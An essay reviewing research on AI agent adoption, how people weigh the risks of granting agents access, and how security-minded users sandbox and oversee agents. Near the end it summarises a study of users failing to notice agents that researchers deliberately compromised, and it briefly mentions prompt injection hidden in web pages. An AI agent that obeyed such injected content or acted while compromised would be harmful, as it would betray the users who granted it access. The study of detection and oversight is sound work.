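At Microsoft, the best predictor of whether an engineer would try an agent was whether colleagues already used it. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed the company's software engineers from January to April 2026. To study who adopts agents, the researchers looked at Copilot CLI, a coding agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. They counted engineers as having kept it if those engineers used it on at least five of the first fourteen days.

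| Compared with engineers who had none of this | Odds of trying it | Odds of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of skip-level peers used it | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| 60 or more days of using Copilot in a code editor | +83% | Between −12% and −15% |
| Two or more code submissions a week | +34% | +31% |

Skip-level peers are engineers who report up to the same manager's manager. An increase of 216% means the odds, not the probability, were 3.16 times as high. If an engineer with no such peers had a 5% chance of trying the agent in a given week, one with many would have about a 14% chance.

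Engineers who were most used to Copilot in their editors were more likely to try the agent but less likely to keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers were open to AI tools but already had one to go back to. Engineers' seniority and years at the company mattered much less than what their colleagues were doing. Engineers in the two most junior grades had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying the agent than mid-level engineers, and engineers in their first year at the company had 11% higher odds than long-serving staff.

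The peer effect fits Rogers's account of innovations spreading through networks, but influence may not explain all of it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that similar engineers tend to work together, so a whole team might have adopted the agent for the same reason. The researchers also excluded anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January. That group may have included the keenest engineers, in which case the study mostly describes the people who adopted it next.

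If people learn about an agent from colleagues, they may pick up their colleagues' settings too. An engineer who first sees a colleague run an agent in bypass mode might assume that everyone uses it this way. She might instead copy a careful colleague's practice of running the agent in a container. The Microsoft data can't show whether this happened, because they record use and not permissions.

### Is there a "tech-savvy" type?

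In the studies reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), people who knew more about AI were generally less inclined to use it. In four polls from the same paper, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more.

In one study, 401 people took a 17-question test of AI knowledge and rated on a five-point scale how often they had used each of five types of AI tool in the previous six months. Average use was 0.09 points lower for each additional correct answer. The relationship remained when Tully and colleagues accounted for general knowledge, readiness to adopt technology and a desire for self-reliance.

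Their explanation is that people who know less about AI are more likely to find it magical. In another study, people with lower scores thought AI was less capable and were more afraid of its effects on humanity, but were still more interested in using it. Awe might make people more willing to grant an agent permissions, while fear makes them less willing. Someone could be delighted that an agent can answer email and still be afraid to connect it to their own account.

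The pattern also depends on the task. In a study of 1,006 people, those who knew less about AI were more willing to have it do jobs that seem to require human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour. The reverse was true for jobs that need only logic or calculation. Agents can do both kinds of job, so a more knowledgeable user might want one to file receipts, while a less knowledgeable user might want it to write a condolence letter, which could require access to mail and contacts.

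Age and sex are no more reliable as guides. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 million users of Ctrip, a Chinese travel platform with a built-in AI assistant. Adoption was 10.7% among users aged 50 and over, compared with 4.6% among those under 24, and slightly higher among women (7.1%) than men (6.0%). Studies of general-purpose AI tools have usually found that early users are younger and more often male. Rogers had earlier reviewed 228 studies of age and early adoption. About half showed no relationship, and the rest more often found that earlier adopters were older.

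Adopters of Ctrip's assistant spent more than twice as long logged in to Ctrip as other users, so they may have tried it simply because they saw its icon more often. The assistant answers questions and points people to products, so people can use it without giving an agent credentials. But companies could add agents to existing apps in much the same way. The first users might then be each app's most loyal customers, whose accounts already contain years of bookings and a saved payment card.

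Developers who are keen on AI can still have concerns about it. Looi (2026), in *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 147 developers and divided them into Enthusiasts, Pragmatists and Cautious. On a five-point scale of concerns about AI-assisted development, the Enthusiasts averaged 3.18 and the Cautious 3.46, a small difference considering that the Enthusiasts used AI for about twice as many coding activities. Developers who worried more about security did have a slightly lower intention to increase their use of AI. The groups' workplaces may also have differed, as 59% of Enthusiasts reported that their organisation had a policy on AI coding, compared with 5% of the Cautious. A policy might make people feel safer using AI, or organisations might write one because their staff already use it so much.

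### From using an agent to giving it access

Receptivity, adoption and heavy use are different things. Tully and colleagues mostly measured how willing people were to use AI. At Microsoft, experience with Copilot in an editor made people more likely to try the agent but less likely to keep using it. On Comet, students adopted the agent at exactly the average rate but made more than their share of requests, while people in finance adopted it at about the same rate and made fewer.

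Heavy use doesn't imply broad access either. The most common task on Comet, at 9% of requests, was helping with course exercises. A student could ask for this every day without giving the agent access to a bank account, while someone who uses it just once a month to pay bills has to grant access to money.

None of these adoption studies recorded how much access people gave agents. Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve more, which is closer to a measure of access, but those users weren't necessarily early adopters.

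*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) examined what people set agents up to do by comparing about 888,000 agent skills, which are files of instructions for particular tasks, with official descriptions of the work in 748 occupations. According to the paper, most of the people who published these files were technically sophisticated early adopters. Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, better-paid work matched the skills more closely. Among those that require a master's degree or more, the match declined as pay rose. However, a programmer can write a skill for bookkeeping without being a bookkeeper, and a skill for preparing invoices doesn't show whether the agent can also send them.

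The most direct evidence on access comes from hypothetical choices. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked participants to imagine training a personal assistant of the future and to decide what data it could share with which apps. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, the 203 participants were all US adults and also rated how familiar they were with AI tools and how often they used them. Their choices varied widely, and the same person might share their location with one app but not another. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether frequent AI users shared more. Even a strong relationship would not show what these people do with real accounts, or whether early adopters differ from frequent users.

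Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners what would make them grant more permissions. Of those who answered, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, based on experience or reputation, and 55.1% if safeguards limited risky actions. Only 23.4% said they would never allow deletion, far fewer than ruled out access to sensitive data. Respondents may have been thinking of files they could restore from a backup, which would make deletion less serious than a leak that can't be undone.

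Two interviewees had become more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with particular agents or models. If trust depends on experience with a particular agent, early adopters won't necessarily grant more. Someone who started later but has used one agent for a year may trust it with much more than an early adopter who switches to the newest agent every few months and has little experience with any of them.

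## How do people judge the risk of giving an agent access?

People who trust an agent because it has worked well for a year are estimating the chance of an accident. Users can often roughly estimate what they would gain from giving an agent access, because they know how long they spend on email, and they may have some idea of how much harm an accident would do. They rarely know how likely an accident is, since that differs between agents, tasks and set-ups, and permission prompts don't include it. Since the late 1960s, researchers have studied how people judge unknown risks, mostly using hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides, or gambles for small sums. Their findings help explain how people decide about permissions, though some of them conflict.

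### Choice and control

People seem to accept more risk from things they choose than from things others impose on them. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure this difference using American accident records. He compared the risk of death from several activities with their estimated benefit in dollars. At the same level of benefit, people appeared to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power.

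Starr's ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk doesn't hold up well. Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed his data in *Revealed Preferences* and found that the involuntary curve rested on four points. Starr had placed one of these, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit figure. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to the voluntary and involuntary activities, the two crossed, so there is no constant ratio between them. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Starr had included caveats, and Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control matter, so the direction of his finding is more useful than its size.

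People who connect an agent to their own mailbox take on the risk voluntarily. The people whose emails are in it didn't choose that risk, and neither did an employee whose company installs an agent on every laptop. Starr's finding suggests that someone could be relaxed about her own agent but indignant about a colleague's with the same permissions. That would fit Kai's extra care with colleagues' work, although he may just think that reviews need more judgement.

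The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes surveys in which people rated hazards on qualities such as how new or controllable they seemed. Ratings of 81 hazards on 18 qualities largely reduced to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards high in dread seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly or unfair to those who bear the risk. Hazards high in unfamiliarity are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier the public thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' ratings were closer to expected annual deaths. Of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

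Agents rarely cause deaths, so people presumably dread them less. Still, the two dimensions help to explain why some permissions worry people more than others. A leak of private mail is harder to notice than a deletion, harder to undo and less fair to the other people it exposes, so Slovic's results suggest that people would fear it more even if both accidents did equal harm. That could be why Salerno and colleagues' respondents ruled out access to sensitive data far more often than deletion. But leaks may in fact do more harm, in which case the respondents were judging the risk correctly.

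Using an agent should make it more familiar, but may not reduce people's dread. After a year of daily use, someone might stop worrying about what an agent does to her files but still be frightened of giving it her bank password. Loss of control probably also explains why Yue's accident attracted so much attention. An agent that quietly copied the same inbox to a stranger could have done more harm, but would have made a much less dramatic story.

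People can also feel in control without making many decisions. *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which an agent answered for each of 450 participants in a group chat about either work or family travel. Participants had supplied real personal data beforehand. Some had to confirm every message, some confirmed only messages that a language model flagged as sensitive, and some confirmed none. When the agent used personal data without regard to participants' privacy preferences, participants worried more about privacy and trusted the agent less. These effects were smaller when participants confirmed only the flagged messages than when they confirmed every message.

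Zhang and colleagues suggest that selective confirmation made people feel more in control. This is a little odd, since those participants made fewer decisions and a model chose which ones. If the model failed to recognise something as sensitive, the agent would send it without asking. A user could therefore feel reassured by the few requests she sees but have no way to judge the data sent without her confirmation.

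### How liking an agent makes it seem safer

People tend to think that beneficial technologies are safe and that dangerous ones have little benefit. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) linked this pattern to people's overall opinion of a technology. Those who liked a technology tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low, while those who disliked it did the opposite. In reality, riskier technologies probably tend to be more beneficial, because societies don't usually tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless.

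The study did not rule out that people asked to rate a risk subtract the benefit first and report what is left, which would produce the same pattern without involving feelings. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested whether feelings play a part.

In one study, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and mobile phones. Half had about five seconds for each rating, to limit their time for analysis. Students tended to rate riskier items as less beneficial, and this tendency was stronger in the hurried group, where the average correlation within each person was −0.45, compared with −0.33 in the other group. (A correlation of −1 would mean a perfectly inverse relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) The difference between the groups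 was only borderline statistically significant.

The other experiment provides better evidence. Finucane and colleagues gave 213 American students short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits. Those who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage hadn't mentioned benefits.

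The passages changed the rating they were meant to change in only half the cases. In that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise stayed the same. The overall result still seems reliable, since *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić and colleagues, 2021) reproduced it in two well-powered studies.

This suggests that someone whose agent has just saved her an afternoon of expense reports might see less risk in connecting it to her bank, though the time saved doesn't make the agent less likely to pay the wrong person. The access that makes an agent more useful usually makes it more dangerous too. The same habit could mislead a security-minded user in the opposite direction. If she is appalled by the idea of an agent reading her mail, she might conclude that it wouldn't be much use anyway and never test it on a spare account.

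Sometimes, though, a good opinion of an agent is evidence that it is safe. A developer who builds a reliable tool may also have built careful safeguards, so a user has some reason to infer one from the other. The inference is weakest for failures unrelated to the agent's usual performance, such as obeying a prompt injection hidden in a web page. A user who has seen months of good work still has little evidence of how the agent would handle an attack it has never encountered.

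### Losses too rare to have happened yet

People who learn about a rare loss from experience tend to take more risks than people who read its probability. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave each of 100 students in Israel three of six choices between gambles. Half the students read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random. They then chose which button to play for real money.

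One of the choices resembles the decision to turn off approval prompts. Answering prompts is like a small, certain loss, while running without them usually does no harm but occasionally does a lot. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

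Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction Hertwig and colleagues expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. Students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times before choosing, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem above, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

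Recent outcomes also influenced choices more than earlier ones did. The second half of the outcomes a student saw predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Rare events are less likely to be recent, so even someone who has seen one may give it too little weight.

The rarest outcome in the experiment had a probability of 2.5%, and a point was worth two cents. Serious accidents with agents may be much rarer and cost far more. An invented example shows how experience could mislead a careful user. Suppose that giving an agent broad access saves $15 a session, but one session in 1,000 ends in an accident that costs $20,000. If sessions are independent, the chance of getting through *n* sessions without an accident is

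0.999^*n*.

Suppose giving an agent access saves $15 a session but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each session of a $20,000 loss. The expected loss is $20 a session, so the access costs $5 a session more than it saves. But 95% of users would have seen only the savings after 50 sessions, and 47% after 750, the two points used earlier to compare newer and more experienced users of Claude Code.

| Accidents in 750 sessions | Share of users | Savings minus losses |
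|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | $11,250 gained |
| One | 35% | $8,750 lost |
| Two or more | 17% | At least $28,750 lost |

The average user loses $3,750, but a user in the top row could honestly tell a colleague that broad access had saved her over $11,000. She would need a much longer record to know whether the access was worth it. Broad access breaks even at one accident in about 1,333 sessions. At that rate, a user would still have a 5% chance of getting through about 4,000 sessions without an accident. At five sessions a day, that would take her more than two years, and by then she would probably be using a different agent.

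Someone who has never run an agent but has read a dozen incident reports may give the risk of an accident too much weight. People tend to overweight rare outcomes when they read a stated probability. Prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes this tendency. If she acts as though the accident happens in one session in 100, she will estimate an expected loss of $200 a session and refuse access. Refusing is the right decision in this example, even though her estimate is ten times too high. If accidents happened in only one session in 10,000, the expected loss would be $2, and the same exaggeration would raise her estimate to $20. She would then refuse access that was worth $13 a session to her.

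Unlike the descriptions in the experiment, incident reports seldom include a probability. Someone who reads about Yue's inbox learns what happened to one person, but not how many other inboxes agents sorted without trouble. The reader has to guess how common such accidents are, and a vivid story could raise that guess.

Researchers disagree about why experience has this effect. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports that Fox and Hadar attributed it to sampling error, meaning that people don't encounter rare events often enough. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error is only part of the explanation. The invented example requires only sampling error, since the users in the top row can be reasoning correctly from everything they have seen. If sampling error were the whole explanation, publishing reliable accident rates would help these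 users a great deal. If people also give too little weight to accidents they have seen, even users who know the rate might slowly return to granting broad access after a loss.

### What people would let an assistant share

People's decisions about an agent's access also depend heavily on what data it requests and why. Wu and colleagues show this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a study of 203 participants and an imaginary assistant that worked across eight areas of life. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it just this once, refuse just this once or never share it.

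| Area | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |

People gave standing consent for health data much more often than for shopping history, even though health data might seem at least as private. The specific data mattered more than the area. For travel tasks, participants gave standing consent for calendar data 43.9% of the time but for cloud drive files only 17.8%, because those files included passport scans and visa records. They sometimes withheld data that the task needed, such as a child's name (65.1% of the time) and a Social Security number (about 46%).

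People also disagreed most about sharing the most powerful data. The standard deviation for account credentials was 0.498, just below the maximum of 0.5 for yes-or-no answers, so participants were split almost evenly on whether to share them. For music listening history it was 0.125, which corresponds to about 98 in 100 people giving the same answer. A single default setting could therefore suit almost everyone for music history, but only about half of people for credentials.

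In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. When participants judged this data necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that many people believe the agent even when it is wrong, though some of these participants may have reasonably disagreed with the researchers, who decided what each imaginary tool required. When participants recognised that the data was unnecessary, they still shared it more than a third of the time, even though every permission question carried a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much.

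The unnecessary requests made people more cautious about granting permanent access. The proportion of participants who never chose "always share" was 17.2% when every request was necessary and 25.6% when unnecessary requests were mixed in. Part of this increase may be because there were fewer questions of the mixed kind, which gave participants fewer chances to choose "always share". But fewer questions can't explain why the proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 78.8%. Participants seem to have noticed some of the unnecessary requests and responded by permanently refusing to share that data.

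People who were more familiar with AI tools chose "always share" more often and "never share" less often. But familiarity isn't the same as early adoption, and age could explain some of the correlation. Participants under 25 gave standing consent 35.0% of the time, compared with 25.5% for those over 55.

The most privacy-conscious participants chose "never share" more often than others, but they also chose "always share" more often than people with moderate concern. Wu and colleagues looked closely at the ten participants whose answers varied most within a single area. All ten rated privacy as very important, and seven used AI frequently. In finance, people in this group often refused to share bank account numbers and passwords but allowed savings goals and payment notes.

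Wu and colleagues then built a program to predict people's choices. The program gave a language model each person's background, stated attitudes and earlier decisions, along with predictions based on what similar people had chosen. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy fell to 66.9% without any earlier decisions from the person, but rose by 10.8 percentage points once the person had answered one to four tasks.

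The 66.9% accuracy is slightly worse than a program would achieve by always predicting "share". The test included only firm decisions to share always or never, and 69% of those were decisions to share. So what people said about themselves was a poor guide to what they would share, while knowing a few of their actual choices improved predictions a lot. *PrivacySIM*, which combines these data with four other studies, similarly found that stated privacy attitudes were often not the best predictor. It also found that people with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict.

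Even the full program predicted that people would share information in 15.2% of the cases where they had permanently refused. That error rate might be tolerable for film preferences, but probably not for passwords. When the program made only its most confident predictions, it was right 94.4% of the time but covered about a quarter of the decisions, so the user would have to make the rest.

### When explanations conflict

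The risk-perception findings all suggest that a heavy user who has never had an accident will probably see little risk in giving her agent more access. She chose the agent herself, is familiar with it, likes it, and hasn't experienced the rare loss. Because each of these reasons would have the same effect, we can't tell from her behaviour which matters most.

New users are a more informative case because the findings lead to conflicting predictions about them. Slovic's work suggests that they should be wary of something so unfamiliar, while the work on liking suggests that excited beginners would see little danger. Each prediction could be true of different people. Rogers's innovators tolerate uncertainty well, so unfamiliarity should put them off less than it does most people.

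The explanations also imply different reactions to an accident. If people rely mainly on recent experience, the victim will become cautious and then relax as successful sessions accumulate. If people judge an agent mainly by how much they like it, she will also start to think it is less useful, although it saves as much time as before. Slovic argued that an accident with a poorly understood technology can alarm people far beyond its victims, because they see it as a warning of worse to come. In that case, strangers who read about the accident might restrict their own agents too. Hertwig and colleagues' study doesn't show what someone would do after both reading about an accident and running 500 successful sessions, because each participant learned either from descriptions or from experience.

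Starr and Finucane also offer different reasons why people who benefit more might grant more access. Starr thought that people knowingly accept more risk for a greater benefit. He estimated that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, though Otway and Cohen found that a power of 1.8 fitted his data on voluntary activities better. Finucane suggests that people who see a large benefit overlook some of the risk. A recruiter who relies on her agent might give it full access to her mail for either reason. Asking her how likely an accident is would help show which one applies. If she is knowingly accepting the risk, her estimate should be about the same as that of an equally well-informed person who refuses access, but if her liking for the agent has influenced her judgement, it should be lower.

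Two people can also make opposite choices without either misjudging anything, if one has more to gain or less to lose. With the invented accident, someone who would save $40 a session should grant access that someone who would save $15 should refuse. To show that either was mistaken, a researcher would need to know what each expected to gain and lose, how likely each thought an accident was, and how often accidents happen with that kind of access.

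## What do security-minded users do differently?

Some people risk less when they use an agent because they run it in a sandbox, where it can do little damage. Setting one up takes both the habit of asking what could go wrong and some technical skill. A user with both might reasonably grant permissions that a merely nervous user would refuse, so security-minded people won't always grant the fewest permissions. Older research on how people protect their passwords, email and computers partly supports this idea.

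### How experts protect themselves

Ion, Reeder and Consolvo (2015), in *no one can hack my mind*, compared the self-reported habits of 231 people who had at least five years' experience in computer security with those of 294 other internet users.

| Practice | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Use a password manager for at least some accounts | 73% | 24% |
| Use two-factor authentication on at least one account | 89% | 62% |
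| Often check that a website's connection is encrypted | 82% | 36% |
| Use antivirus software | 63% | 85% |
| Often click links from people they don't know | 38% | 12% |

Two-factor authentication asks for something besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone.

The experts weren't more cautious in every way. Fewer of them ran antivirus software, though more may have used operating systems that need it less. They were three times as likely to click links from strangers. In interviews before the survey, a few experts said they ignored advice they gave to others because they could tell when something was safe. One admitted to opening emails from strangers "all the time" while telling their mother not to.

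They may have been right to trust their judgement. But Ion and colleagues also cite a study of a large company where staff with technical job titles encountered more malware than staff with less technical titles. The technical staff may have taken greater risks or spent more time at their computers.

Password managers are the closest parallel to agents, because users trust a single program with all their credentials. Experts were more willing to do this than non-experts, some of whom refused, including one who preferred to memorise passwords because "no one can hack my mind". Experts accepted the risk of keeping all their passwords in one place because they could then have a different strong password on every account, which stops a leak at one site from exposing the others.

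In *Replication* (2025), Ortloff, Tang and colleagues repeated the survey ten years later with 990 non-experts and 75 experts. Two-factor authentication had become much more popular, but most people still didn't follow experts' advice about password managers.

Both surveys define experts by their years of work in security, which isn't the same as being security-minded. For example, a bookkeeper who wonders who else can open the payroll file would count as a non-expert.

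Taking an interest in security doesn't guarantee good results either. In *Do or Do Not, There Is No Try*, Forget and colleagues (2016) interviewed people whose home computers they were monitoring, and found that those who were more engaged in looking after their computers did not necessarily have more secure ones. Users can work hard at measures that achieve little, as Yue did when she purged her agent's instruction files.

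### When ignoring advice makes sense

Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often being sensible. Following the advice takes everyone a little time every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. He imagines an attack that hits 1% of users each year, with each victim losing ten hours, which averages six minutes a year per user. A precaution that takes more than about a second a day therefore wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

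By the same reasoning, approval prompts often take more time than they save. The invented mail accident has a 2% chance of happening each year and would take up 100 hours of the user's time. Prompts that always prevented it would save two hours a year on average, or 30 seconds per working day. If each prompt takes three seconds to read, ten prompts a day would use up that saving. Clearing out one old mailbox in the earlier example took a hundred prompts.

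Setting up a read-only credential or a sandbox takes most of the work. If setup takes two hours and prevents the same accident, it saves that much time within a year and needs little work afterward, at least until the agent needs access to something new. A user who clicks through prompts may therefore be careless, or may have put her effort into a more useful safeguard.

Herley's argument depends on losses being small and on banks refunding most of them. A refund can't undo the leak of a private letter, and a user who counts only her own hours leaves out the harm to the people who wrote to her. An average also hides big differences between users. A solicitor who would lose 2,000 hours to an accident could justify spending ten minutes a day on perfect prompts.

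### Worry and skill

Protection motivation theory also covers whether people think they can protect themselves. The psychologist Ronald Rogers (not the Rogers who studied diffusion) proposed it in 1975 to explain how people respond to health warnings. In its later form, people judge how severe and likely a threat is and how well they could cope with it. To judge how well they could cope, they consider whether a precaution works, whether they could carry it out, and how much money, time or effort it would take.

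Suppose an agent with permission to run any command would save its user 30 hours a year, but has a 10% chance each year of destroying files that would take 400 hours to replace. The expected loss is 40 hours a year, so someone who sees the risk clearly and can't reduce it should refuse that permission. Another user is just as worried but knows how to run the agent in a sandbox that contains only copies of her files. She would lose five hours to an accident there, which lowers the expected loss to half an hour a year. Even if the sandbox takes three hours to set up, she should let the agent run any command in it.

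Someone who had never thought about the risk would grant the same permission on the computer that holds the original files. A researcher who counted only permissions would see no difference between this person and the user with the sandbox, and both would seem more reckless than the user who refused.

The theory therefore predicts that worried people will grant more permissions if they know how to contain an agent, and that people with this skill will use it more if they are worried. If both are true, security-minded users could on average grant as many permissions as other people, or even more, while still limiting the damage their agents can do. Worried people who see nothing they can do are harder to predict. Some will refuse to use an agent, while others may just stop thinking about the danger.

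Nobody seems to have tested the prediction by measuring worry, skill and permissions in the same people. The evidence on how careful users control agents is better.

### Setting limits before the agent starts

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

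All 17 saw a need to constrain agents but put very different amounts of work into it. One kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default mode and had "not messed around with the configurations too much". Many drafted a plan with the agent before it started and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately.

They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never set out to read its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect they didn't need to, because the tasks were small and developers could check the results soon afterwards. Two developers said that correcting an agent midway was unreliable. One found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

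How closely they reviewed the finished work depended on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy "letting the agent just run wild" on a quick demonstration. Several relied on passing tests instead of reading the code.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards suits code because a developer can usually reject a bad change before anyone relies on it. Reviewing an email after the agent has sent it doesn't undo the sending, so a developer with good habits for code might be poorly protected when she connects the same agent to her mailbox.

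Some of the limits these developers set in advance were also weaker than they appeared, because most relied mainly on prompts, which the runtime doesn't enforce. The runtime also doesn't enforce the file of standing instructions that one developer called "the most important asset".

One developer seems to fit the prediction about skill. They experimented with agents in "very secure environments" such as a sandbox, gave them "unrestricted" autonomy on new prototypes, and checked an agent's plan but not its intermediate steps. The interviews don't show whether the sandbox led to the looser supervision, or whether this developer used both on the same projects.

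OpenClaw users also describe setting limits in advance. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 73,093 Reddit posts, written between 31 January and 26 April 2026, in which people described using OpenClaw themselves. The researchers used a language model to help select the posts and to label each one by what mattered most to the writer, which part of the agent it concerned, and whether the writer had got what they wanted.

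Roughly a tenth of the posts were mainly about what the agent could access. These writers usually described risk in terms of access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered, and they had set that access when they installed the agent. One had put OpenClaw on a rented server "to avoid it having access to my files". Another planned to use only models running on their own hardware for internal material. A third listed settings for owners to change after installation, including turning on sandbox mode and forbidding certain tools.

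Ma and colleagues also distinguish standing limits from requests that need an answer during a task. Users seemed content to set a rule beforehand or check a record afterwards. One had a single standing rule that "nothing sends without a human". Users were much less happy when an agent interrupted them about steps they thought they had already approved. One user asked how to stop a Mac mini from requesting permission for things they had told it to do, and thought the requests meant they had set it up wrongly.

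The claim that people settle access at installation rests on a small part of the 73,093 posts collected. The researchers counted labels in all of them, but only one researcher read excerpts, a sample of 240, to learn how people described their choices. Only 40 of these excerpts came from posts about the agent's reach, half about risk and half about getting useful work done.

Other excerpts describe people who kept giving agents more access after installing them. One user was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent. Someone who sees access as a risk may decide how much to grant at installation, while someone who mainly wants the agent to do more may keep adding to it. Ma and colleagues counted posts rather than people and did not identify who was security-minded, so their data can't confirm this. Still, a person who rents a server to keep an agent away from their files is probably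 security-minded.

### Who notices a compromised agent?

Limits set in advance matter more if users can't tell when an agent has gone wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether users can tell. They had 303 people each do three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with agents the researchers had compromised. Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning: a notice at the start, a reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious. After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual.

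With the notice at the start, participants noticed something in 8.6% of tasks, counting those who answered "unsure", and correctly described the problem in 2.7%. The share who noticed something was 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. It isn't clear how many people saw each warning, because the paper's text describes three groups of about 100 but its tables list 183, 60 and 60.

Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which IT professionals noticed less than other users did. Since everyone did three tasks, we can use the reported percentages and group sizes to estimate the number of tasks in which people noticed something.

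| Warning | IT professionals | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 14 of 207 (6.8%) | 33 of 342 (9.6%) |
| Reminder beside each reply | 16 of 87 (18.4%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) |
| Alert that interrupts | 14 of 63 (22.2%) | 31 of 117 (26.5%) |
| All three | 44 of 357 (12.3%) | 84 of 552 (15.2%) |

With the notice at the start, the professionals would have matched the other users if they had noticed something in six more tasks. If the two groups were equally observant, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 24% of the time. The professionals did worse with each of the three warnings, but a gap as large as the combined one would still appear about 22% of the time. Both calculations treat every task as independent, but one person's three answers probably resemble each other, which would make such gaps more likely to arise by chance.

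Li and colleagues present the two coding tasks as the most dramatic cases. Professionals noticed something 0% and 9.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for other users. But the counts may be small, since these percentages would fit 0 and 2 of 22 professionals and 3 and 5 of 37 other users. The researchers also say they assigned coding and medical tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so the two groups may have done a different mix of tasks overall.

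The evidence is therefore too weak to show that technical expertise makes people less observant, but it suggests that IT professionals aren't much better than other people at noticing a compromised agent. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed less often than people with less education (4.6% against 10.7%), and that gap is harder to attribute to chance. However, those degrees can be in any field, so they aren't a measure of technical expertise.

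Having an IT job also doesn't make someone security-minded. The 119 professionals were everyone who gave IT or technical work as their occupation, and many may never have worked in security. The group could include both people who are habitually suspicious of software and people who just enjoy using it.

The evidence that a sceptical disposition helps is somewhat better. The 85 participants who noticed a problem had started with slightly less trust in AI than the 218 who did not (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). They were also more likely to report having previously "heard of or experienced" problems with AI (81% against 65%), though some may only have heard of them.

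In a separate analysis, people who reported earlier problems or were unsure also noticed something in more tasks (9.5%, compared with 5.0% for everyone else). Starting trust made almost no difference in that analysis (8.2% for less trusting people and 8.3% for more trusting people), so knowing that AI can fail may matter more than a general reluctance to trust it.

Li and colleagues attribute noticing something odd to a "security mindset", partly because participants who said they relied on personal judgement noticed something in 19.6% of tasks. Their figures imply a rate of about 10.8% for everyone else. But participants reported what they had relied on after finishing the task, and seeing something odd would have given them a reason to start using their own judgement. Participants who distrusted the agent's output also noticed more, but they may have distrusted it because of what they noticed.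 Measuring security-mindedness before the tasks could avoid this problem.

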